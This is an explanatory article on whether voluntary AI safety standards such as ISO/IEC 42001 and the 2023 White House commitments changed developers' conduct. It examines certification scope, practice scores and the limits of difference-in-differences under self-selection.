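# Estimating whether voluntary AI safety standards changed developers' behaviour, with difference-in-differences and synthetic control

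## Voluntary AI safety standards and who has adopted them

A voluntary AI safety standard is a published set of rules for building or running AI systems that no law requires companies to follow. Some are short pledges, such as the commitments that several large developers made at the White House in 2023. Others are detailed documents that an outside auditor can check a company against. The first international document of this kind for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023.

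The certificate a company receives for passing the audit is evidence that its practices met the standard at the time. It is much weaker evidence that the standard caused those practices, because a developer that already has a safety team, written policies and regular testing can pass with little extra work and is also among the most likely to apply.

Measuring whether voluntary standards changed developers' behaviour requires estimating what an adopter (a company that has signed a commitment or holds a certificate) would have done had it not adopted. This counterfactual cannot be observed. The effect on adopters, called the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), is the average difference between what they did and their counterfactual.

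An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Company A follows 12 of 20 listed safety practices in 2024, obtains a certificate in 2025 and follows 16 practices in 2026. It had already hired a head of safety before it applied, and its largest customers had begun to ask for test results, so without the standard it would have reached 15. The effect of adoption is one practice, although the company improved by four. Company B never applied and follows 10 practices in 2026. Anyone who simply compares the two companies in 2026 finds a gap of six:

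gap between A and B = effect on A + (A's counterfactual − B's conduct)

6 = 1 + (15 − 10)

The five practices in the bracket come from self-selection, meaning that companies choose whether to adopt, for reasons that may also affect their later conduct. A researcher with real data could observe the 16 and the 10 but not the 15.

Difference-in-differences and synthetic control both try to estimate how adopters would have behaved if they had not adopted a standard. Difference-in-differences takes the change among adopters and subtracts the change over the same period among companies that did not adopt. Synthetic control builds a weighted average of non-adopters that matches an adopter's record before adoption, and uses that average as the counterfactual. Both methods require knowing which companies adopted, when they did so, and what adoption consisted of.

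### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 was officially published on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). Any organisation that provides or uses AI products can apply it, whatever its size. It is a management system standard, which means it prescribes how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and reviews risks, but does not set a level of product safety. It has the same clause structure as other ISO management standards, including ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so a company that already holds one of those certificates has many of the processes it needs.

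The standard, ISO (2023), requires a company to first decide which of its activities the management system will cover. Top management then adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and provides resources. Next, the company writes its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks and designs a procedure for assessing risks to itself, individuals and societies. It compares the results with the criteria and ranks the risks for action. Later clauses cover staff competence, record-keeping, monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and the correction of failures.

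For each risk that needs action, the company chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, although a note to the definition says they "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." Annex A of the standard lists reference controls. An unsigned website, ai-era.pages.dev's *ISO/IEC 42001*, counts 38 of them and says they cover subjects such as data governance, bias mitigation and the management of third parties. Others concern the AI policy and the allocation of roles. The company must compare its chosen controls with Annex A to make sure it has omitted nothing necessary. It may leave out a listed control or add one of its own if it records its reasons in a document called the statement of applicability. Designated managers then approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

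The standard also requires an AI system impact assessment, a formal, documented procedure for working out how a system could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, so a company that had never written down how outsiders might misuse its product would have to do so. Of all the standard's requirements, this one comes closest to what people usually mean by AI safety.

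ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability (say, giving real help to someone who is building a biological weapon) at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. It also sets no tolerable failure rate or minimum level of model safety. Its introduction states that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Two developers with equally capable models could therefore write quite different risk criteria, follow them faithfully and both pass. Firmer limits can enter only through the AI policy, which must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and these can include laws. However, those laws also bind companies without a certificate.

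A standard of this kind could still affect safety. Assigning a named person to a risk, or making a manager sign off on the risk that remains, may well change what an organisation notices and fixes. The change should be largest in companies that had no such routines, but those companies also have to do the most work to pass. If most adopters were already well prepared, the standard may have little effect on them even if it would considerably change other companies. The estimated effect on adopters is then a poor guide to what would happen if a government made the standard compulsory.

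### The audit and the certification scope

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, according to its *How to verify an accredited certification*. Separate certification bodies carry out the audits, and national accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. A certificate is accredited if it comes from a certification body that has passed such a check.

The audit has two stages. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*, Stage 1 typically takes one or two days. The auditor reviews the design of the management system, mainly its policies and documents, and judges whether the company is ready for the full audit. Stage 2 typically lasts one to three weeks, depending on the audit's scope. The auditor interviews staff, watches procedures in operation and gathers evidence that the company has put its controls into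 practice. NSAI, the Irish standards authority, bases the length of its audits on the number of employees involved in the AI lifecycle, then adjusts for features of the business and its AI systems. Certified companies then have surveillance audits, typically once a year, and a full recertification every three years. The certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate.

An auditor can establish whether a company follows its own procedures through a few weeks of interviews and document checks. These are a poor substitute for testing how a model behaves, which the standard does not require the auditor to do.

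Auditing practice is still young. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard that sets extra requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, came out in July 2025, after the first AI developers had announced their certificates (ISO, 2025). BSI, one of the large certification bodies, gained American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 only in March 2026, in addition to its British and Dutch accreditations (BSI, 2026). Certificates from 2024 and 2026 may therefore reflect somewhat different audits, which matters when averaging their effects.

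Certification scope matters more. This is the set of products and units that a certificate covers, and the company draws its boundary. Under the standard's definitions, if the scope takes in only part of a larger company, the word "organization" refers to that part alone, and "top management" means the people who run that part. A developer could certify the division that sells an AI product and leave out the research division that trains its most capable models. In that case conduct in the research division would show little or no effect of the certificate, and a measure covering the whole company would mix the two. (A narrow scope has one advantage, since it allows a comparison of certified and uncertified products within one company.)

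### Which AI developers hold certificates

Four developers have described their certificates on their own websites: AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business; Anthropic (2025), the maker of the Claude models; IBM, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, an article by its employees Gauthier and Leist; and Salesforce, which sells business software.

| Developer | Date of announcement | Certification scope | Other details |
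|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract, Amazon Transcribe | First surveillance audit in November 2025, with no findings |
| Anthropic | 13 January 2025 | "Our AI management system"; the announcement names no products | Auditor: Schellman |
| IBM | No date on the page | Granite language models | Auditor: Schellman. Process took under three months, with no non-conformities |
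| Salesforce | No date on the page | Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI | Announcement quotes a partner at the audit firm BDO |

The table is a partial list. It omits Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which may or may not hold a certificate. An evaluator would have to check each one before using it as an adopter or a comparison company.

It is hard to confirm which developers are certified. ISO directs people who want to verify a certificate to CertSearch, a worldwide database that includes only accredited certificates and may not include all of those. The German accreditation body, DAkkS, explains in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not hold German certification bodies to the international rule on using the database, and adds that publishing data there may breach accreditation law. A search that finds no certificate for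 a developer therefore supports the entry "none found" but not "not certified". If an evaluator wrongly places a certified developer in the comparison group, and the standard did improve conduct, some of the improvement appears in both groups and the estimate is too small.

The certifications in the table differ so much in scope that being "certified" is hardly a single treatment. AWS lists services that it sells to customers, including tools that extract text from documents and transcribe speech, but the list does not include the training of Amazon's own models. IBM's certificate covers a family of language models. Anthropic's announcement refers to the company's management system as a whole, and readers can check the exact scope in the certificate, available through Anthropic's online Trust Center.

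The announcements also contain some evidence about self-selection. Anthropic describes its certification as building on existing work, including its safety research and its Responsible Scaling Policy (its public framework for managing risks from more capable models). Gauthier and Leist attribute the clean result at IBM to "mature AI governance practices" and present the certificate as validating years of investment. Both accounts are consistent with developers adopting because they already worked in roughly the required way. However, these are marketing texts, and companies have an incentive to tell customers that they were already responsible and are unlikely to announce that auditors found serious gaps and made them close them. The absence of findings in AWS's surveillance audit indicates that the services still conformed after a year, but not whether anything had improved.

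### How many certificates exist

The ISO Survey counts valid accredited certificates worldwide each year, and the 2025 edition is the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001. Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, announced the results in October 2026. Its announcement, *ISO Survey 2025*, reports more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards in the survey on 31 December 2025, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001.

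Far fewer organisations appear to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group published on LiveNews.co.nz, places the company among fewer than 400 certified organisations worldwide. It gives no source for the figure, and a newly certified company benefits from making the group look select, so the figure needs checking against the survey's own count. If it is about right, there are about 4,000 ISO 9001 certificates for every organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001. For information security, a field closer to AI, GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* lists 96,709 certificates to ISO/IEC 27001 at the end of 2024.

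Growth in these counts can also reflect changes in who reports. In GlobalSTD's summary, ISO 9001 certificates rose 76 per cent, from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024, even though the standard is decades old. The increase of 636,140 is close to the 651,851 certificates listed for China in 2024, which suggests that much of it came from a change in reporting rather than from new adopters. Early counts for ISO/IEC 42001 could jump for the same reason.

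The several hundred certified organisations help very little with this estimate because of who they are, although their number would be adequate for many statistical purposes. KPMG Canada (2026) is an advisory firm that describes its certification as practical experience it can share with clients who face the same questions. The Datatech Times' *Vocalbeats.AI wins ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI governance* (2026) is about a Singapore-based maker of AI apps that renewed two other ISO certificates at the same time. Aventra sells workforce and compliance software, and advertises its certificate as a way for customers to skip months of checks on a new supplier.

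None of the three is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The conduct that matters most at a frontier developer includes testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting the model from theft and deciding whether to delay a launch. A firm that builds an app on someone else's model does little of this, so its record cannot show what a frontier developer would have done without a certificate. Pooling all the certified companies would give a more precise estimate of what the standard does for software vendors and consultancies. That estimate would be useful, but it might not apply to frontier developers.

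Adopters also have different motives. A vendor that seeks a certificate to get through procurement may care little about AI risk, but the customers who want the certificate may also send questionnaires and demand test results, which could change the vendor's conduct independently of the standard. A frontier developer may be thinking more of regulators or its own staff. A correction for self-selection that works among vendors could therefore fail among frontier developers.

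More certificates would not remove the shortage either. There are few frontier developers, and each one that adopts a standard leaves the comparison group. If all of them held a certificate, there would be no frontier developers left to compare them with.

### When adoption begins

Both methods divide time into periods before and after adoption. For ISO/IEC 42001, at least three events could mark the boundary: the company decides to seek certification, it makes changes to pass the audit, or it receives the certificate. Usually only the certificate has a public date, and even that can be missing, as it is on the pages from IBM and Salesforce.

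The choice of start date can reverse a conclusion. In an invented example, another company follows 10 of 20 safety practices when its board decides to seek certification. It adds four practices over the next eight months to prepare for the audit, and one more in the year after it receives the certificate. Comparison companies add one practice in each of these periods. An evaluator who measures from the certificate date finds a gain of one practice at both the adopter and the comparison companies, and reports no effect. Measuring from the decision gives a gain of five against two, an effect of three practices. The results differ because the audit preparation was the main change the standard caused, and using the certificate date counts it as part of the "before" period.

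Outsiders rarely know when a company decided to seek certification, and counting from that date can credit the standard with changes it did not cause. A board worried about AI risk may, at the same meeting, decide on certification and pay for a larger testing team that it would have wanted anyway. The date when preparatory changes began would be better in principle, but those changes come gradually, and a company with sound routines may make hardly any. IBM's certification process took under three months, but Gauthier and Leist do not specify whether that includes the preparation or only the audit.

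For some questions, the certificate date is the right one to use. Annual surveillance audits and the risk of losing a certificate that customers rely on both begin only after certification. If the standard works mainly by making companies keep following their procedures year after year, its effect should appear after certification and might build slowly. A company might also relax once it has the certificate, which would also show only from that date.

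When a company's internal dates are unknown, the standard's publication on 18 December 2023 gives a rough earliest date for the start of its preparation. AWS announced its certificate about eleven months after publication, and Anthropic just under thirteen months after. Most of their preparation probably fell within those intervals, although ISO circulates drafts before it publishes a standard, so a well-informed company could have started sooner. An evaluator can therefore use conduct before publication as the baseline, leave out the months between publication and certificate, and measure conduct again afterwards. This keeps most of the preparation out of the baseline, but it requires records of what developers were doing in 2023. It also stretches the comparison over two years or more, long enough for new laws, new models and public incidents to change the conduct of both adopters and comparison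 companies.

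## What scores of AI companies' conduct show

Most records of developers' conduct from 2023 onwards are practice scores, which are numbers that summarise a company's safety practices, usually as the share of listed indicators it meets. Researchers have scored AI companies on their promises to the White House, on how openly they describe their models, and on safety in general. An evaluator would like to use these scores as the before and after measurements.

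### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The signatories made eight commitments. They promised to red-team their models (have people attack them to find failings), to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. The last two commitments are to research societal risks and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments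 in Context* that the text does not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore keep its promise and still release a model whatever the tests found.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on public evidence up to 31 December 2024. They accepted only what a company had deliberately published about itself, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They gathered documents by hand, then ran an AI search for every pair of company and indicator to find more. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship.

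Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 items separately, with a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 items, or 75.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but two people who answer yes or no will often agree by luck. The final scores award about 53 per cent of the points. If each scorer said yes at that rate, they would agree by chance on about half of the items. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that removes chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, would then be roughly:

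(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

Statisticians usually call that level of agreement moderate. The two scorers disagreed on 117 items, about seven per company. A different team might resolve some of those disagreements the other way, and signing a commitment could easily change a company's score by only one or two indicators.

The mean score was 53 per cent (52 in the abstract of the conference version), and scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. Average scores were 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated content, 64 per cent for public reporting, 35 per cent for red-teaming and 34 per cent for rewarding outside reports.

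Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety in advanced AI, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent.

### Why these gaps are not effects

Neither gap measures what the commitments changed. All 16 companies had signed, so there is no comparison company, and nobody had scored them on these indicators before they signed, so there is no baseline.

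Companies earned some points for conduct that predates the commitments. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a source from 2019, and Meta's two points for climate research and a deep learning course rest on sources from 2022. The AI search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. Counting earlier conduct is reasonable when judging whether companies now do what they promised, but an estimate of the commitments' effect on adopters would then include things the companies would have done anyway.

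The gap between early and late signatories has another problem, which appears when the companies are sorted by both signing date and Forum membership.

| Signed | Forum members: mean score | Other companies: mean score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 74.4% (6 companies) | 36.7% (Inflection only) |
| September 2023 | No companies | 44.6% (8 companies) |
| July 2024 | No companies | 13.3% (Apple only) |

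The six Forum members are the July 2023 signatories other than Inflection. No later signatory belonged to the Forum, so Inflection is the only company that could help separate the effect of signing early from that of membership. It scored below the September average, contrary to what one would expect if signing early raised scores, but it is only one company, and a small one compared with Google or Microsoft.

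Forum membership does not explain the scores either. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum five days after they signed, according to Ee and O'Brien, and Amazon and Meta did not join until May 2024. Members are large or well-funded companies at the front of the field, with staff who can write safety reports. Membership also raises the score directly, because Wang and colleagues gave every member two points out of 30 on the grounds that the Forum lets companies share information. Those two points account for 6.7 percentage points of the 33.7-point gap.

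The researchers thought it unlikely that the gap arose because the July group had had more time to publish, since both groups had more than 15 months. They suggested instead that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the gap comes mostly from self-selection and partly from the White House's choice of whom to approach first.

The printed figures should also be checked before the scores are reused. The eight September scores listed in the text average 42.9 per cent, not the printed 44.6. The difference comes from Palantir and Scale AI, which both score 36.7 per cent in the text but 47 and 40 per cent in a chart of all the indicators. The chart's figures restore the printed mean. Adobe's 36.7 per cent matches its own table of indicators, which contains 11 points out of 30, although it appears between a 50.0 and a 43.4 in an otherwise descending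 list and a score of 50.0 would also restore the mean.

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the security of model weights, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results, because of how they scored Palantir. They awarded it all three points by default because they judged that it does not develop frontier models. The average is 22.9 per cent with those points and 16.7 per cent without them. The ranking of the groups is the same either way.

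### Disclosure and conduct

Palantir was not alone in receiving points by default, because a company can meet some yes-or-no indicators without doing anything. Eight signatories make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label, yet they received the points for labelling. Inflection got four of its 11 points this way. Without those four indicators, it met seven of 26, or 27 per cent instead of 37. If such a company launched an image generator without a watermark, its score would fall even though it had dropped no safety practice.

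Yes-or-no indicators also hide differences of degree. Cohere earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, while OpenAI earned the same point with a standing network of outside experts. If a company signed a commitment and then moved from a single event to a permanent programme, its score would not change. Companies near the top of the scale also have less room to improve. Anthropic met 24 of the 30 indicators and could gain at most six more, which distorts any comparison of its gains with those of a company that started lower.

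The most serious problem is that the scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ a good deal from what they do. Ten of the 16 companies scored zero for model weight security. Some of them may have weak security, but others may protect their weights well without disclosing how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full disclosure could itself weaken security. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it had not published evidence that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

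Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations. They note that Meta also encrypts messages end to end, so it cannot detect when people use them to exploit children sexually. They credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them, to treat all companies alike.

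The distinction between disclosure and conduct matters even more for certification, because a company has to write documents such as impact assessments to pass the audit. Publishing a summary of them then takes little extra work.

Suppose a developer follows 14 of 20 listed practices and has published evidence of nine. While preparing for the audit, it adopts one more practice and publishes evidence of that one and of three it already followed.

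change in score = new practices disclosed + old practices disclosed for the first time

4 = 1 + 3

The practice score rises from nine to 13, but the developer's conduct has improved by only one practice. An evaluator who treated the rise in the score as the change in conduct would report an effect four times its true size, even with a perfect counterfactual. Scores can also miss real improvements. Impact assessments and internal audits are usually confidential, so if a company began to study misuse seriously because of the standard but published nothing about it, its score would not rise.

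If a standard aims for transparency, disclosure is the right outcome to measure. For safety, better measures would be facts that outsiders can check without relying on the company's account, such as whether independent testers had a model before its release, whether the company paid people who reported flaws, and how the model performed in other people's safety tests. Each covers only a small part of what a management system is supposed to improve, and a model's test results depend on much besides management. I would still give more weight to a modest change in these facts than to a large rise in a disclosure score.

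### Scores from before and after certification

Two projects have scored developers more than once. The older is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe the development, properties and use of their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025.

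Changes in method account for much of this movement. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. In 2024 it kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, in which they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of the new points came only from clarification. For example, several companies explained that they used no human labour to create training data. For the 2025 round the team rewrote many indicators and added companies it had never scored, including xAI, which scored 14. Some companies sent no report, and the team gathered the evidence itself for six of the 13, including Anthropic.

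The other project is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts read the evidence on each company and grade the company in each of six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot recalculate the grades with fixed weights to see whether a company's conduct or the experts' judgement has changed.

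Besides the companies' own documents, the experts see news reports and benchmark results. For instance, they judged the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Companies can also add evidence by answering a survey.

| | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 | November 2024, July 2025, December 2025, July 2026 |
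| Companies that recur | In all three rounds: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | In the 2024, December 2025 and 2026 rounds: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) |
| Indicators | Same 100 in 2023 and 2024, many changed in 2025 | 35 in December 2025, 37 in July 2026 |
| Rounds before November 2024, when AWS announced its certificate | Two | None |
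| Rounds before January 2025, when Anthropic announced its certificate | Two | One |

The list of companies in the first AI Safety Index comes from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes an IEEE Spectrum article. The count of 35 indicators comes from The American Bazaar.

The first round of the Transparency Index is the only round in either index that can safely be treated as unaffected by audit preparation, because it is the only one from before ISO published the standard in December 2023. The second round could show whether future adopters were already improving faster than other companies, but the index switched to company reports between the two rounds, which makes that hard to judge. The AI Safety Index graded Anthropic only once before the company announced its certificate, about two months earlier, when Anthropic had probably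 finished most of its preparation. The index does not grade Amazon, IBM or Salesforce.

The published scores provide little evidence about the effect of certification, because a rough estimate varies widely with the choice of comparison companies. Between 2024 and 2025, the Transparency Index scores of Amazon and Anthropic fell by 2 and 5 points, an average of 3.5. Google's fell by 6, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29, an average of 16.3. If those three companies held no certificate, which an evaluator would have to confirm, the estimated benefit of certification using difference-in-differences is 12.8 points. Adding Mistral, whose score fell by 37, to the comparison group raises the estimate to 18 points. Leaving out both Mistral and Meta lowers it to 6.5.

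None of these figures is a credible estimate of ISO/IEC 42001's effect. Wan and colleagues list these changes only for companies whose scores fell, so the calculation omits any company that improved. The AWS certificate covers four cloud services, while the index scores Amazon's flagship model. Some indicators were also rewritten. An evaluator could use only those that stayed much the same, such as the nine on computing power, but a certificate gives a company little reason to publish its energy use or hardware.

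By contrast, Anthropic, the certified company, improved less than OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the AI Safety Index. Its overall grade rose one step, from C in 2024 to C+ in July 2026, while both rivals rose at least two steps, from D+ or lower to C. Anthropic started from a higher grade, and the indicators changed between those dates, so this is no stronger evidence that certification did harm than the Transparency Index is that it helped.

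In the latest round, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Outsiders can check this by comparing dated documents. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certification evidently did not stop it from weakening or dropping its pledge, and nothing in the standard would have, since it sets no capability threshold.

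Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist.

### The missing studies

No published study appears to have used a comparison group to estimate how ISO/IEC 42001, or any other voluntary AI commitment, affected developers' conduct. Wan and colleagues come closest, comparing companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI with companies that did not. Signatories scored slightly higher in 2025, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

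This comparison includes non-signatories, which the White House scoring does not, but it has no earlier scores on the same indicators. American companies also scored slightly higher than others, and companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. With 13 companies in all, it is hard to tell whether signing raised scores or whether the companies that signed were already more inclined to make commitments and complete reports.

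Researchers could do a better study of the White House commitments with existing material. Wang and colleagues have published their criteria, their search scripts and the reasons for all 480 scores. The same criteria could be applied to archived copies of company websites from before July 2023, and to developers that never signed. This would still measure disclosure, and old web pages are incomplete, but it would add the baseline and comparison companies that the original scoring lacked.

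## Difference-in-differences when companies choose to adopt

Once an evaluator has scores for adopters and comparison companies from before and after adoption, the difference-in-differences calculation takes one line:

estimate = (adopters after − adopters before) − (comparison companies after − comparison companies before)

Each term is a group average. In an invented example, adopters' average practice score rises from 50 to 70, while the average among comparison companies rises from 30 to 40:

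(70 − 50) − (40 − 30) = 10

Subtracting the earlier scores removes whatever puts adopters 20 points ahead in both periods. Subtracting the comparison companies' change removes whatever raises every company's score, such as a new law. The remaining 10 points are the effect on adopters only if adopters would also have gained 10 points without the standard. Suppose they had already planned to expand their safety teams and would have gained 16. They would then have reached 66, so the true effect is 4 and the other 6 points are bias:

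estimate = effect on adopters + (adopters' change without the standard − comparison companies' change)

10 = 4 + (16 − 10)

Parallel trends is the assumption that the bracket equals zero. Write Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) for a company's scores before and after the adoption date if it never adopts, and E[ · | group] for a group's average. The assumption is then:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | adopters] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | comparison companies]

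An evaluator can calculate the right-hand side, because comparison companies really did go without the standard. The left-hand side is a counterfactual.

The parallel trends assumption still allows a good deal of self-selection. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (Marx, Tamer and Tang, 2023) shows that the assumption is equivalent to a constant gap between the groups. Better-run companies can be the ones that adopt, as long as their lead would have stayed the same without the standard. In the example, their lead would have grown from 20 points to 26, so the assumption fails.

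### Why companies adopt

Whether the lead would have stayed constant depends on why companies adopted. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, which they last revised in July 2026, work out the connection. They start from the information on which companies base the decision, such as their traits, past scores or plans, and ask when parallel trends holds for every adoption rule that uses this information. Their answer is that the information must not predict how much a company would change without the standard:

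E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | information] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0)]

If the information doesn't predict the change, no rule based on it can sort the fast improvers into one group. If it does predict the change, a rule could let only companies with an average or smaller expected change adopt, with a coin toss deciding which of them do. Adopters would then improve less than comparison companies even if the standard did nothing, so parallel trends would fail.

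This proves only that some adoption rule would break parallel trends, and the rule companies actually followed might not. Ghanem and colleagues reply that outsiders seldom know the exact rule, particularly when many people share the decision. Even when the rule is known, parallel trends can depend on a coincidence. In one of their simulations, trends were parallel only for a few exact combinations of how heavily decision-makers discounted the future and how closely shocks in the two periods moved together. An evaluator relying on parallel trends in such a case would have to justify one of those combinations.

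If an evaluator assumes nothing about how companies decided to adopt, they could have based the decision on any information, including later events that affect their conduct. The parallel trends condition then holds only if every company would have changed by exactly the same amount without the standard. An evaluator can check whether that is plausible by looking at comparison companies. The Transparency Index scores of Google, OpenAI and Meta fell by very different amounts between 2024 and 2025. If none of the three held a certificate, their changes without the standard clearly differed, so the evaluator has to defend a narrower assumption about how companies chose.

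The most favourable case for difference-in-differences is that developers chose whether to adopt based on fixed traits, such as having founders who cared about safety from the start or selling mainly to banks or hospitals that like certificates. Such a trait causes no bias if it adds the same number of points in both periods, because the subtraction removes it, but it does cause bias if its effect changes. Suppose safety-minded leadership adds 20 points while models are weak and 26 points once stronger models give the safety team more to test. The estimate is then biased by 6 points, even though the trait itself is fixed. This seems a serious worry because developers' models changed so much after 2023.

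Companies may also choose on their past conduct. A low score might embarrass a developer into seeking a certificate, while a high score might make the audit look cheap. Parallel trends then requires leads and lags to persist in full: without the standard, a company 10 points above average must on average still be 10 points above it in the next period. Practice scores probably do not behave like this, since part of any very high or low score comes from luck, such as a safety report that came out just before the scoring date. Ghanem and colleagues write ρ for the share of a lead that persists and, assuming one value of ρ for all companies, derive the bias:

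bias = (ρ − 1) × (adopters before − comparison companies before) + difference in later surprises

The last term is zero unless companies based their choice partly on later events that their earlier records did not predict. If it is zero and ρ = 0.8, the hypothetical 20-point lead gives a bias of −4 points. Without adoption, the lead would have shrunk to 16 points, so the true effect is 14 points and the estimate of 10 is too low. If adopters had started 20 points behind, the bias would have been +4 points.

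Anthropic's grade on the AI Safety Index rose less than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had started lower. This may be because early leads fade, which could happen even if certification had helped Anthropic.

Ghanem and colleagues try the formula on an American job training programme, for which a randomised experiment provides a benchmark. In 1975, before the training, participants earned $12,119 less on average than the comparison workers. Difference-in-differences puts the effect on 1978 earnings at $3,621, about twice the experimental estimate of $1,794. Estimates of ρ are 0.603 and 0.695, depending on the method. If later surprises did not differ between the two groups, these values imply upward biases of about $4,800 and $3,700. If the difference was the same as before the programme, the implied biases are about $2,800 and $1,600. The actual bias was $1,827, so all four predictions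 have the right sign but only roughly the right size.

Companies may instead weigh expected gains against costs, which economists call Roy-style selection. Difference-in-differences then requires that neither the gains nor the costs predict how a company would have changed without the standard. This is fairly safe to assume for costs that depend on something stable, such as an existing ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but much less so for costs that depend on a company's plans. A developer that is about to appoint risk managers for its own reasons can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cheaply, because it will do most of the work anyway. Low costs then predict both adoption and a large improvement that the standard did not cause. This may be the most damaging kind of self-selection for studies of ISO/IEC 42001, and outsiders can rarely see it.

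### Decisions that respond to results

Marx and colleagues look more closely at companies that react to their own results. In their starkest case an outcome is either good or bad, and everyone with a bad outcome adopts. Applied to ten invented developers, five publish their safety tests and five do not, and the five that do not all seek certification. Suppose that the standard has no effect and that one company in each group would have changed its practice anyway. The share that publishes rises from 0 to 20 per cent among adopters and falls from 100 to 80 per cent among comparison companies:

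(20 − 0) − (80 − 100) = 40

A standard with no effect appears to raise publication by 40 percentage points, because adopters could not publish less than they already did and comparison companies could not publish more. In this case, the parallel trends assumption holds only if no company would have changed its practice without the standard.

The reaction can be less direct. A developer may rely on its own routines for a few years, suffer a serious incident, conclude that the routines are weak and apply for a certificate. Marx and colleagues show in a simple model that parallel trends fails when such learning changes decisions, except where conduct would have stayed the same anyway. Parallel trends can still hold when a company acts on a guess about the future, such as by adopting partly to find out whether certification works, if it learns nothing new from its record without the standard.

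When weak companies adopt a standard, Marx and colleagues also suggest estimating a range instead of a single effect. They assume that, without the standard, adopters would still have scored no higher than comparison companies but would have gained at least as much. The effect then lies between the gap in scores after adoption and the difference-in-differences estimate. If adopters rise from 30 to 50 and comparison companies from 50 to 60 (invented figures), the range runs from −10 to 10. The method does not suit adopters that started ahead of comparison companies, and Anthropic and IBM suggest they did when describing their own certificates.

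### Changes made before the certificate

Parallel trends is not enough if the standard has already altered the baseline. Economists also assume no anticipation, which means that before the adoption date adopters behave as they would have if they were never going to adopt. Certification almost guarantees a breach, because audit preparation comes before the certificate. If it accounts for 5 of the adopters' 50 points in the first example, a clean baseline would be 45:

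(70 − 45) − (40 − 30) = 15

The estimate of 10 therefore misses 5 points of the change that adoption caused. An estimate can also be too high, because a company that expects to hire a certification consultant next year may put off improvements until then, which lowers its baseline.

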